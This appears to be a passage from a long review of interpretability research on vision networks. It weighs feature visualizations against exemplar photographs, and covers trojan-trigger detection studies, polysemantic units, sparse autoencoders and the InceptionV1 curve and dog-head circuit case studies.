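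The study had no exemplar condition. Casper and colleagues argue that methods based on a dataset can't reveal a trigger that is absent from the dataset. This is correct for the patches, since no ordinary photograph contains the researchers' smiley, and it is a real advantage of synthetic images. Exemplars could therefore do worse than synthetic images on this task, as the argument that predicting single units is too narrow a test requires.

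For the natural-feature trojans, exemplars could rival synthetic images. The researchers planted these trojans by relabelling photographs that already contained the trigger, about one in every 1,500 photographs overall. If forks, the trigger for "cicada", are equally common among the 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 contain one, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". Someone who listed the photographs that the network wrongly labels "cicada" would probably notice the forks. Synthetic images also worked best on these trojans, so it would be worth comparing them with this simple method.

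People identified the natural-feature triggers almost as often with SNAFUE's photographs (77%) as with the best synthetic images (80%). But SNAFUE needs synthetic patches to find its photographs, so they are not exemplars of a unit. The result suggests that synthetic images can be useful for searching even if people learn just as much from the photographs the search finds.

Some of the scores may overstate how well the methods work. People had to choose one of eight options even if the images looked like nothing, and a meaningless pattern can resemble the right answer by chance. For example, images from one method, TABOR, looked essentially like random noise, yet 45% of people correctly chose jellybeans for one of the style trojans. Casper and colleagues also point out that planted faults tend to be strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than the faults a network picks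 up in ordinary training.

### Guessing secret triggers

A follow-up competition let researchers investigate a network freely instead of only looking at a fixed set of images. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges. In one, entrants submitted images or captions for the 12 known trojans, and 100 people answered the same multiple-choice questions as before. An improved version of the robust feature-level adversaries beat the previous best score of 49%.

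In the other challenge, entrants had to discover "by any means necessary" four secret natural-feature triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They knew which wrong answers the triggers produced. They had no options to choose from, so lucky guesses were unlikely.

Prototype Generation was the entry most like ordinary feature visualization. It optimizes pixels directly, with only light regularization, and favours varied images. Its creators found that maximizing an output unit tended to hide the trojan behind features the network had properly learned for that category, so they changed the objective. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organizers' results page, ranks the method last of the four featured entries in the multiple-choice challenge. Yet its creators identified three of the four secret triggers, missing only the potted plant, which they guessed was a Christmas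 tree.

This is the best evidence here that the complaint about narrowness is partly right. The images helped the public less than rival methods did, but they were still useful to researchers who could examine them at length and try out ideas. However, the two challenges involved different trojans, and the public's questions included the style trojans, which no method has reliably revealed. The entrants could also use any other method, so their success may not be due to the images alone.

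People can also find triggers without any pictures. An entry called TextCAVs produced only lists of words. It estimates how sensitive the network's answer is to each of many concepts, and picks out those to which the faulty network is much more sensitive than an ordinary one. Its creator guessed all four triggers correctly, as did the team behind the improved adversaries. The entrant who used SNAFUE guessed only the spoon correctly. For the trigger that makes the network answer "punching bag", they guessed boxing gloves, which an ordinary network might also associate with punching bags.

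The competition had no exemplar entry either. It shows that researchers can find an unknown fault with the help of synthetic images, but not whether they would have found it as easily by looking through photographs the network gets wrong.

### Predicting a whole model's decisions

Most people who need an explanation of a network care about its final answers, not its units. In forward simulation, a common test of such explanations, a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses the model's output. This task is broader than predicting one unit, because the output depends on many units together.

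Borowski and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2020, including studies with text, tables and images. Studies in which explanations helped people slightly outnumbered those with inconclusive or negative results. There is no general scale for how good an explanation is, so each study compares its explanations with its own baselines, and scores can't be compared across studies.

These studies can't support feature visualizations, because they tested other kinds of explanation. Borowski and colleagues knew of no earlier human study that measured how well feature visualizations help people predict what happens inside a network. Many explanations of a network's decisions are attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods for making such maps, using images with a planted patch, and measured how well each map matched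 the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

Exemplars have also done well as a control for explanations of decisions. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen as an example of a task on which exemplars were more effective than attribution maps. That study tested a different kind of explanation on a different task from the Tübingen experiments, so exemplars can be a strong baseline outside of predicting single units.

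## Whether units with several meanings explain the weak results

Another defence of feature visualizations accepts the forced-choice task and blames the units. Many units are polysemantic, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, nobody should expect one unit to have one meaning. People who failed to predict such a unit may have seen accurate pictures of something that makes no sense on its own. The argument has four steps:

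1. Many units respond strongly to several unrelated things.
2. People find such units hard to predict, whichever images they see.
3. The forced-choice studies tested people on units.
4. So the weak results are the fault of the units, not of feature visualizations.

Units with several meanings could plausibly explain low scores. But the strongest evidence against feature visualizations comes from comparing them with exemplars, and each experiment used the same units for both kinds of image. If a confusing unit makes both kinds harder to use, it lowers both scores without changing the gap between them.

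### A unit for cats and cars

Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Suppose two thirds of the photographs that activate it most show cats and one third show cars. Nine exemplars drawn from these photographs will almost always include both, since the chance that none shows a car is $(2/3)^9$, or 2.6%.

A participant may not know what the unit is for after seeing these nine reference photographs, but can still do the prediction task. If the strongly activating query image shows a car, it looks like about three of the references, while the other query image probably looks like none of them. A participant who picks the query image that best matches any single reference will be right more than 99% of the time.

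Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, wrote a program that answers in this way. For each query image $x$, it measures the similarity to each of the nine references $x_1, \dots, x_9$ and keeps only the highest value:

$$\text{match}(x) = \max_{k=1,\dots,9} \text{sim}(x, x_k)$$

The program then picks the query image with the better match. A unit with two meanings is no harder for it than a unit with one, provided both meanings appear among the references.

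The nine synthetic images would depend on where each search ends. Each search climbs from noise to a nearby peak, so if cat faces are easier to reach, all nine images may show cats. A participant would then be right about the cat photographs and guess about the car photographs, for a score of 83%. If some searches end at cats and others at cars, and both are recognizable, the participant will do as well as with exemplars.

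The worst outcome is an image that blends the unit's meanings. A unit's activation is an average over positions, so the program can raise it by putting whiskers in one corner and a headlight in another, or by drawing something halfway between the two. A viewer might recognize neither. Photographs rarely have this problem, because whiskers and headlights seldom appear together in real scenes.

Whenever Borowski and colleagues needed more than one synthetic image of a unit, they added the term that favours differences between images, which reduced the risk of near-identical images. But they suspected that this term, along with settings they had not tuned for each layer, had spoiled some images. For one unit in mixed3a, for example, the direction of the stripes was clear in the photographs but looked random in the synthetic images.

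### Low scores and the gap between them

Let $c_E$ and $c_V$ be people's accuracy with exemplars and with feature visualizations on units that have one meaning. Let $\ell_E$ and $\ell_V$ be the accuracy they lose because real units often have several. The gap that an experiment measures is then

$$(c_E - \ell_E) - (c_V - \ell_V) = (c_E - c_V) + (\ell_V - \ell_E)$$

Polysemantic units explain part of the lead held by exemplar photographs only if they lower scores with feature visualizations more than scores with photographs. If they lower both equally, photographs would keep their whole lead on units with a single meaning. To explain all of the ten-point lead in the first experiment, polysemantic units would have to lower scores with feature visualizations by at least ten points more than scores with photographs.

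Having several meanings may reduce the usefulness of a unit's feature visualizations more than that of its photographs, because visualizations can miss some meanings or blend them together. But the reduction could instead be larger for photographs, which contain a lot besides what excites the unit. A mixture of cats on sofas and cars on streets offers more misleading clues than a set of cats alone. If photographs are affected more, their advantage over feature visualizations would be larger for units with one meaning than it was in the published studies.

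The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues helps separate these possibilities. In one condition, people saw a single strongly activating image. A photograph of a cat leaves out cars just as a synthetic cat does, so missing meanings should affect performance about equally with either kind of image. People still did nine points better with photographs. A blend of meanings in the synthetic image could explain this lead, but a missing meaning can't easily explain it. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, the lead grew to 19 points. We would expect that growth if the extra photographs revealed further meanings and the extra synthetic images did not, although elimination could produce the same pattern.

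Too much variety can make both feature visualizations and photographs less helpful. In the first experiment, people struggled with the feature visualizations for one unit in mixed4d and the photographs for one in mixed5b. Both sets seemed too diverse to the researchers, who also had trouble identifying any concept in the mixed4d unit's feature visualizations.

Units with several meanings are a poor explanation for the low scores in the occlusion task. Both query images in that task come from one photograph, and if a unit responds to cats and cars, the photograph will usually contain only one of them. Someone who has seen both among the references needs only to check in which query image the patch covers that object. The unit's second meaning interferes only if the references don't show the object in the photograph.

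### Hand-picked units

If polysemantic units cause the gap, it should shrink for units that researchers picked because they looked clear. Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked and random units and found no significant difference with either kind of image. How much this result can rule out depends on the numbers and on how the researchers picked the units.

The researchers hand-picked only 9 of the 45 units, one from each Inception module. All nine came from the branch that pools neighbouring activations, while the 36 random units came equally from all four branches. Seven of the hand-picked units came from a list that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had presented as interpretable. The list had no suitable units for mixed5a and mixed5b, so the researchers chose those two themselves.

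A unit can also look interpretable while having several meanings. Unit 55 could easily be hand-picked if its feature visualizations happened to show only cats. Picking units by appearance probably favours those with attractive synthetic images, which should help feature visualizations in the comparison with photographs. Even so, people did better with photographs on the hand-picked units.

Ten participants judged nine units, giving 90 answers for each kind of reference. If the answers are treated as independent, the difference between hand-picked and random units has an error of about ± 9 points for feature visualizations and ± 6 for photographs. The result for feature visualizations is therefore compatible with a ten-point benefit from hand-picking, as large as the whole gap between visualizations and photographs. Hand-picking had little room to improve scores with photographs, because people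 already averaged 92% with them.

In an appendix, Borowski and colleagues report a significant advantage for hand-picked units when the two kinds of image are pooled (p = 0.035). They conclude that any effect is small. A fairer conclusion is that picking probably helps, but the experiment can't determine by how much. The defence depends on whether picking narrows the gap, and the error on that change is about ± 11 points. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the gap persists for clear-looking units, but the gap could be half as large for them.

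The gap can disappear for individual units. All ten participants answered correctly with both kinds of image for unit 720 of mixed5a, the bird unit used in the occlusion task's instructions. This was one of the two units that the researchers picked themselves.

### Replacing units with directions

A more direct approach is to replace the units with something that should have fewer meanings. Klindt and colleagues did this without human participants, using 256 units from an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They looked for directions with fewer meanings by clustering images according to their pattern of activation across all 256 units. Each cluster defines a direction, and an image scores highly on it if its pattern resembles the cluster's typical pattern.

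They measured a direction's readability by how much the five images that most activate it resemble one another, according to a separate network built to approximate human judgments of similarity. The clusters scored higher than the units, a small sparse autoencoder, and three older methods for finding directions. Clustering improved on both the more readable half of the units and the less readable half.

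The researchers also added pairs of units together. Most sums were less readable than the better unit of the pair, but a fair number were more readable than either, which fits the superposition hypothesis.

No participant judged these directions, so the result depends on how well the automated measure matches human judgment. The researchers checked the similarity network against the human answers that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had collected for units of another ResNet-50. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the network scored at most 0.71, and it did best in early layers. They therefore confined most of their analysis to an early layer, although cat faces and car fronts are features of later ones.

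A bigger problem is that clusters also beat units in untrained networks, which have learned no features to store in superposition. Similar pictures still produce similar activations in these networks, so clustering the activations groups similar pictures. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the photographs and the clustering method rather than from recovering features the network learned.

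#### Human scores for directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 participants for three experiments comparing units with directions. The experiments were modelled on the prediction task and used nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs as references. Half of the participants saw photographs for units and the other half for directions.

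To find a direction for each unit, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activate the unit most. They described the layer's activations for these photographs as sums of ten patterns:

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each row of $A$ contains the activations for one input, each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ records how much of each direction the input contains. Because no entry can be negative, the method can only add patterns together, which tends to separate the activations into parts. The researchers kept whichever of the ten directions was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs. For unit 55, this might be a direction for cat faces.

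In the second and third experiments, the researchers also made it harder for participants to answer by recognizing categories. If all the strongly activating references are fish and all the weakly activating ones are dogs, a participant can pick the fish without knowing whether the unit responds to scales or fins. Where they could, the researchers chose weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories, but they judged from looking at the trials that this only partly solved the problem.

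| Experiment | Units | Directions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, related categories | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, related categories | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 4.4 |

(The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. VGG16 is an older convolutional network.)

People predicted the responses of directions better than those of units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew when matching by category became harder. Scores for directions also rose with depth in both networks, while scores for units showed no significant trend. The directions mattered at least as much as the units for the networks' decisions, so they were not easier to interpret simply because the researchers had picked unimportant ones.

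Colin and colleagues also measured how far each direction $d$ spreads over the $p$ units of its layer:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the direction's entries and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is its length. The result is 1 if the direction uses a single unit and 0 if it uses all units equally. With four units, a direction that uses two of them equally gets about 0.59. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so directions in ResNet-50 were more spread out across units, as one would expect if it had more superposition. ResNet-50 also gained more from the switch to directions. That agrees with the polysemanticity explanation, but two networks are too few to establish a pattern.

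This is good evidence for the first half of the defence, that testing units makes networks look harder to understand than they are, but the study has two limitations. The researchers kept only the dominant direction for each unit, so participants never had to make sense of the car half of a unit like 55. They also didn't judge random directions or directions from an untrained network, the control that had complicated the result of Klindt and colleagues.

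Switching to directions improved people's scores with photographs by 4 to 9 points. On units of InceptionV1, photographs led feature visualizations by 10 to 19 points. If cleaner features improved scores with photographs by as much for InceptionV1, they would have to improve scores with feature visualizations by 14 to 28 points to close the gap. Units with several meanings would therefore explain the gap only if having several meanings lowered scores with feature visualizations about three times as much as scores with photographs. This estimate is rough, because the networks differ and the method may have cleaned up the units only partly.

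### Unreadable units and the average

With the automated interpretability score, researchers can do a similar analysis for many more networks. As Colin and colleagues describe it, a program measures how similar each query image looks to the references, and a classifier uses these similarities to predict the right answer. The scores correlate strongly with human ones.

Using this score, Zimmermann and his colleagues found that most networks have a substantial number of readable units. Networks differ mainly in how many very unreadable units they have. VGG16 averaged 89.3% and ResNet-50 averaged 87.4%. If readable units scored 92% and unreadable ones 50%, about 6 in every hundred units would be unreadable in VGG16 and about 11 in ResNet-50. A difference between two networks can therefore come entirely from a small minority of units.

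Colin and colleagues point out that researchers often attribute units with several meanings to superposition. If that is right, comparing networks by their units underrates the networks whose features share units most. In their experiments, the units of ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about equally easy to understand, but ResNet-50's directions were easier to understand than VGG16's.

However, a unit can be unreadable without being polysemantic. It could respond to a single pattern that people have no name for, which is one of the difficulties Borowski and colleagues noticed in their hard units. A direction that represented only such a pattern would be just as unreadable. A few unreadable units also can't by themselves explain why people do better with photographs, because they lower the average whichever images people see.

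### Sparse autoencoders for vision models

The argument that units with several meanings explain the weak results assumes that better objects to test exist and that researchers can find them. Most recent work on cleaner features uses sparse autoencoders, and the evidence that these succeed in vision models is mixed.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report one of the more favourable results. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words into groups within groups, so that the ImageNet category "Pembroke corgi" belongs to the corgis and the corgis to the dogs. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet categories that activate it, found the smallest WordNet group that contains them all, and calculated

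$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories in the group that activate the feature}}{\text{all ImageNet categories in the group}}$$

A feature that responds to every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1. A feature for cats and cars would have very low coverage, because the smallest group that contains both also contains many other things.

Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 sparse autoencoder features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 random directions and none of the model's original features. Examples from the last layers include features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Training clearly produced something that random directions lack, but only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 autoencoder features passed. The test is too strict in one way, since a good feature for snouts or stripes doesn't follow WordNet's groups. It may also unfairly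 favor sparse features, which respond to few categories by design, over the original features, which are rarely inactive.

#### Comparing features with human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with labels that people had given to photographs. One collection labels the colours, shapes and patterns of birds, and another labels everyday objects. For each label, the researchers looked for the feature that is active for the same photographs, and scored the agreement as

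$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts photographs with both the label and an active feature, $FP$ those with only the active feature, and $FN$ those with only the label. They also tried combining up to three features, and treated the combination as active if any one of them was.

A feature can match a label because it responds to something that appears alongside the labeled attribute, so they added a test with edited photographs. An image-editing model changed a single attribute, such as turning a bird's plain breast spotted, and left the rest alone. This should switch on the features for the new attribute and switch off those for the old one. If, after editing, the "spotted" features are active in 40% more of the photographs and the "plain" features in 30% fewer, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

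On this test, trained autoencoders did far better than untrained ones and random activations, which scored close to zero. This is the best evidence here that vision autoencoders find features that correspond to concepts people can name. Cleaner features would have supported the defence better, though. Combinations of features matched the labels better than single features did, so one concept is often split among several features. All the autoencoders also scored well below a classifier trained on the labels, which shows that the models' activations contain information about these concepts that single features miss.

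Using larger autoencoders, which give a longer list of directions, did not reliably help. In several cases, they matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. That would happen if some of the additional features matched a label by coincidence or by detecting something that accompanies what the label describes.

#### Random baselines and disagreeing measures

Some common measures of autoencoder quality can't distinguish a trained autoencoder from a useless one. Klotz and colleagues checked the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Averaged over features, it was about the same for trained autoencoders, untrained ones and random activations. A high average therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder learned anything in training, though the score was designed for single features, not whole autoencoders.

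Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a harder control on language models. They fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did about as well in tests of editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

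The results of Klotz and colleagues don't contradict this. Their control was an untrained autoencoder, which is much easier to beat than one trained around random directions. The harder control would be worth running with their labelled photographs, because the results for language models may not carry over to vision.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used language models as judges. They cut images into 16 squares and used a model to describe each square. They then gave a language model the descriptions and a feature's activations, and had it infer what the feature responds to and, from that, predict the feature's activations for other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Average scores for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and were not strongly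 related to the MonoSemanticity score or other common measures.

The low scores are hard to interpret because errors by the captioner or the language model lower them, as do poor autoencoders. In the simplest kind of autoencoder the researchers trained, about half of the features were active at once, so the activations were barely sparse. The check against human judgment was also small. It used 16 people and two features, and found a correlation of 0.62 with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.87. But if the usual measures disagree this much, a researcher can't use any one of them to certify that a set of features is clean.

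### The missing comparison

The defence remains untested on its decisive point, because none of these studies shows some people synthetic images and other people exemplars of the same cleaned-up features. Klindt and colleagues left synthetic images out because people had done worse with them in the earlier studies. They thereby assumed that the result for units also holds for directions, which contradicts the defence. Colin and colleagues used only photographs in their human experiments on directions, and everyone in their later clicking and description tasks saw both photographs and synthetic images. The other autoencoder studies relied on labels, categories or captions.

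Output units offer indirect evidence, since training gives each of them one intended meaning. Geirhos and colleagues found that feature visualizations of output units still activate most of the network very differently from photographs of the same category. This suggests that synthetic images would have a problem even if every unit had one meaning, but it doesn't show how well people would do with visualizations of such units.

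A suitable experiment would show four groups exemplars of units, feature visualizations of units, exemplars of directions, or feature visualizations of directions. The defence predicts that people who see exemplars will score higher for units, and that this lead will shrink or vanish for directions. Colin and colleagues had about 65 people per condition and measured each score to within about 1.5 points. Four groups of that size would measure the change in the lead to within about 3 points, which is enough to tell whether a lead of 10 or 19 points has disappeared. Two more groups should judge random directions, to check that any improvement comes from what the network has learned.

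## What the circuit case studies claim and how they support it

The circuits researchers knew in 2020 that many units have several meanings. They built their case on a few families of units that each seemed to have a single meaning, and spent months studying some of them. Feature visualization was only one of their methods, and some of their evidence depends on it more than the rest.

### Three speculative claims

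In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They call this universality.

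Olah and colleagues describe their claims as speculative and compare them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues think a strong version of an idea is worth stating even if it may turn out to be just as wrong.

The first claim rests mostly on experience from thousands of hours spent looking at individual neurons. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. (The total presumably includes layers inside the modules, whose outputs have only about 5,500 channels.) Some of those 3,000 neurons got less attention than others. The researchers sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families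 such as line detectors, but they spent only a few minutes on many units and regarded many of the families as categories of convenience.

Universality has the least support. Olah and colleagues call their evidence for it anecdotal. They saw curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. A proper demonstration would require finding matching features across several layers of several models, with the same pattern of weights between them. If the claim is false, circuits research could continue but would have to focus on a handful of important models.

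A later experiment adds a little support. Many units in InceptionV1 are rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of one another, which the researchers call equivariance. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly but still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for fur that parts in a certain direction. The researchers count this as a successful and fairly demanding prediction. But the article gives no measured responses for the new features, so the match seems to rest on what they look like.

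### Ten units for curves

The researchers' main case is a family of ten units in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own preferred orientation. The researchers chose curves because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and ears or faces, which many people doubt networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and these units are only a few layers from the pixels.

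The researchers break down the statement that these units detect curves into several claims:

- causality: the curve itself excites the unit, not something that tends to accompany curves;
- generality: the unit responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and almost regardless of colour, brightness and texture;
- purity: the unit has no meaningful second function.

They also claim that the ten units together cover all orientations. Most of the detailed evidence concerns one unit, number 379, because some of the work was slow and manual. The researchers measured single neurons, whereas the human studies used averages over the image.

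#### Synthetic images and photographs

When the researchers optimized images for the curve units, they always got curves, even when they added the term that rewards variety. They infer causality from this, because the program added everything in the picture to raise the activation. They also infer purity, because optimizing for a unit that responded about equally to two things should sometimes have produced the second. This evidence depends on feature visualization. It supports causality better than purity, since the optimization can settle on a nearby local maximum and repeatedly miss another. The researchers point out that a unit could behave quite differently when it is less active, and that the only way to find out is to examine its responses to real images.

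They therefore collected photographs from the whole range of unit 379's activations. The photographs that activate it most strongly contain curves like the one in its feature visualization. Those that activate it weakly contain imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly rotated. Most of those with activations near zero show straight lines or no arcs. Those with the most negative activations contain curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation.

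Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. His labels separated cleanly by activation, and nearly every image with a high activation was a curve.

High activations are very rare, however. Unit 379 is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata noticed no curve in many of the images that activate it weakly. To decide how much the weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each activation level $a$ by how often it occurs, which gives its contribution to the unit's average output, $a\,p(a)$. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output.

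The researchers regard 55% as a conservative figure that fits the curve hypothesis. The remaining 45% belongs to images that Cammarata had put in the other two groups, but they think many of these contain subtle curves that he missed. To check, they calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to unit 379 by multiplying its activation by its weight to unit 379, then made a feature visualization of the contributions. The visualizations showed curves in many of the doubtful images.

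This check is less convincing than it sounds because the main inputs to unit 379 also detect lines and smaller curves, so a picture made from them would probably contain pieces of curve whatever the photograph showed. Sorting photographs by activation doesn't require feature visualization, although Cammarata defined his categories by comparison with the unit's synthetic image. Explaining away the 45% does require it, so the purity claim depends on the technique more than the other claims do.

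#### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs can mislead in another way, because many of those that excite unit 379 most strongly show clocks. Someone who saw only these photographs might call the unit a clock detector. To address this, the researchers drew simple curves and varied their orientation and radius.

The best of these drawings raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. They had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the feature visualization. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The unit responded less to angles than to curves, and its response grew as the researchers rounded off the angle's corner. It also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

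The drawings are the best evidence for generality. They also support causality, because a bare arc has no surrounding object, such as a clock, that could cause the activation instead. This test doesn't need feature visualization, since exemplars could also have suggested drawing curves. Barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes altered the activation by several standard deviations, so the researchers call the units fragile.

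To test whether the ten units detect the same thing at different angles, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one unit. As they turned, that unit's response fell and the response of the unit with the next orientation rose. This test doesn't require feature visualization either. Olah and colleagues conclude that the units cover the full 360 degrees, but a more detailed plot of the units' responses to drawn curves shows two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly fill the gaps.

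### How edges become curves

The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Before the ReLU, the value $z$ of a neuron in mixed3b is a weighted sum of what earlier units detect at the positions around it:

$$z = b + \sum_u \sum_{i,j} W^{(u)}_{ij}\, h_u(i,j)$$

Here $h_u(i,j)$ is the activation of earlier unit $u$ at position $(i,j)$, $W^{(u)}$ is the grid of weights from that unit, and $b$ is a constant.

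An invented example shows how such a sum can turn edges into curves. Suppose a unit that should detect an arch has inputs from detectors for rising, flat and falling edges at the left side, top and right side of the arch.

| Edge detector | Weight at left | Weight at top | Weight at right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falling | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An arch has a rising edge on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right, so the sum is 3. A flat line at the height of the top gives 1. A bowl has a falling edge on the left and a rising one on the right, and its flat part is too low to count, so it gives −2. If $b$ is −1, the unit's output after the ReLU is 2 for the arch and 0 for the other two. The positive weights follow the tangent of the curve.

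InceptionV1 repeats this pattern over several layers. The third convolutional layer combines edges into tiny curves, the next layer, mixed3a, has larger curve detectors, and mixed3b has full curve detectors. Each connection from a curve detector in mixed3a to one in mixed3b is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

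The negative weights probably explain why the early detectors respond weakly to curves facing the wrong way, while the full ones don't respond to them.

When two full detectors prefer curves 90 degrees apart, their grids also differ by a rotation of about 90 degrees. Olah and colleagues show this in their article on equivariance for four detectors, which they say they chose because their weights are clean and evenly spaced. Less tidy units might not follow the pattern as closely.

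The labels for the earlier units usually come from feature visualizations, but the researchers could, at least in principle, interpret the curve units without visualizations. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixel colours, so a reader can see which patterns activate each unit and work upward from there. This is far easier for curve units, which are only a few layers up, than it would be for a unit that detects dog heads.

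Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything besides curves would excite the curve units. This is evidence that the units are pure curve detectors, and it relies less on feature visualization, or not at all. But they also report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and these could implement a rare second function.

The weights going out of the curve units provide similar evidence. Units in the next layer that take input from the curve units detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. A circle detector, for example, is excited by curves that bend around its centre. The researchers found the same arrangement in several layers, with larger curves forming larger circles. This evidence depends on correctly identifying what the later units detect, so it is less independent of feature visualization than the drawings are.

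### A hand-built copy

The most unusual test was to build curve detectors from scratch. Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without any training, according to the researchers' account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed drawn curves to both the hand-built units and InceptionV1's own curve detectors. The two responded in approximately the same way over a range of radii and orientations.

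The comparison is between numbers, so it needs no feature visualization. It is good evidence that the algorithm the researchers describe is enough to detect curves. If they had badly misunderstood the edge and line units, a copy built on that understanding would probably have failed.

The copy's success can't prove that InceptionV1 works the same way, since two different programs can give the same answers. The weights are better evidence of that. Agreement on drawn curves also doesn't rule out a second function, because a unit that also responded to some kind of fur would do just as well in this test. The researchers also knew in advance what the finished units should respond to, which makes their success less surprising.

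### Dog heads and cars

For units deeper in the network, the researchers relied more on weights and pictures. Their dog-head circuit spans four layers and ends in a unit that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and the final unit combines them. A network could easily get such a unit without separate pathways, by responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

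Let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway fully inhibited the other, the final unit would compute

$$\max(0, L - R) + \max(0, R - L) = |L - R|$$

which is high when one kind of head is present and zero when the evidence for both is equal. Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit has some of this either-or behaviour. The weights also show where things have to be. Units for a head with a neck, for example, respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck.

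*Zoom In* promised to test this account by editing the weights. In his talk later that year, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. This is a better kind of evidence than a picture because the account predicted the result and could have been wrong. A full test would also check that the classification of left-facing animals is unaffected, and that removing a random other unit causes fewer errors on right-facing ones.

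In the third case, the layer after mixed4c spreads the signal from a car unit over dog units. Olah and colleagues find this surprising because the network already had a clean car unit and then mixed it with dogs. They take it to mean that units with several meanings are in some sense deliberate, rather than just a failure to separate cars from dogs.

The car circuit has been tested much less than the curves. *Zoom In* supports it with weights and labelled units, but doesn't test it with drawn cars or a hand-built copy of the circuit. A later automated method for extracting circuits recovered all four of the circuit's units, three in mixed4b and one in mixed4c. It also found other car-detecting units in the layers it examined, so the published circuit is probably only part of how the network detects cars.

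### Pictures as names for units

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the researchers' practical method for reading weights. The article compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, in which the instructions (here, the weights) are visible but the variables have lost their names. To interpret the weights, the researchers choose a unit, find the earlier units with the largest weights to it, and draw each grid of weights next to a feature visualization of the unit it comes from. The feature visualization thus serves as an automatic variable name.

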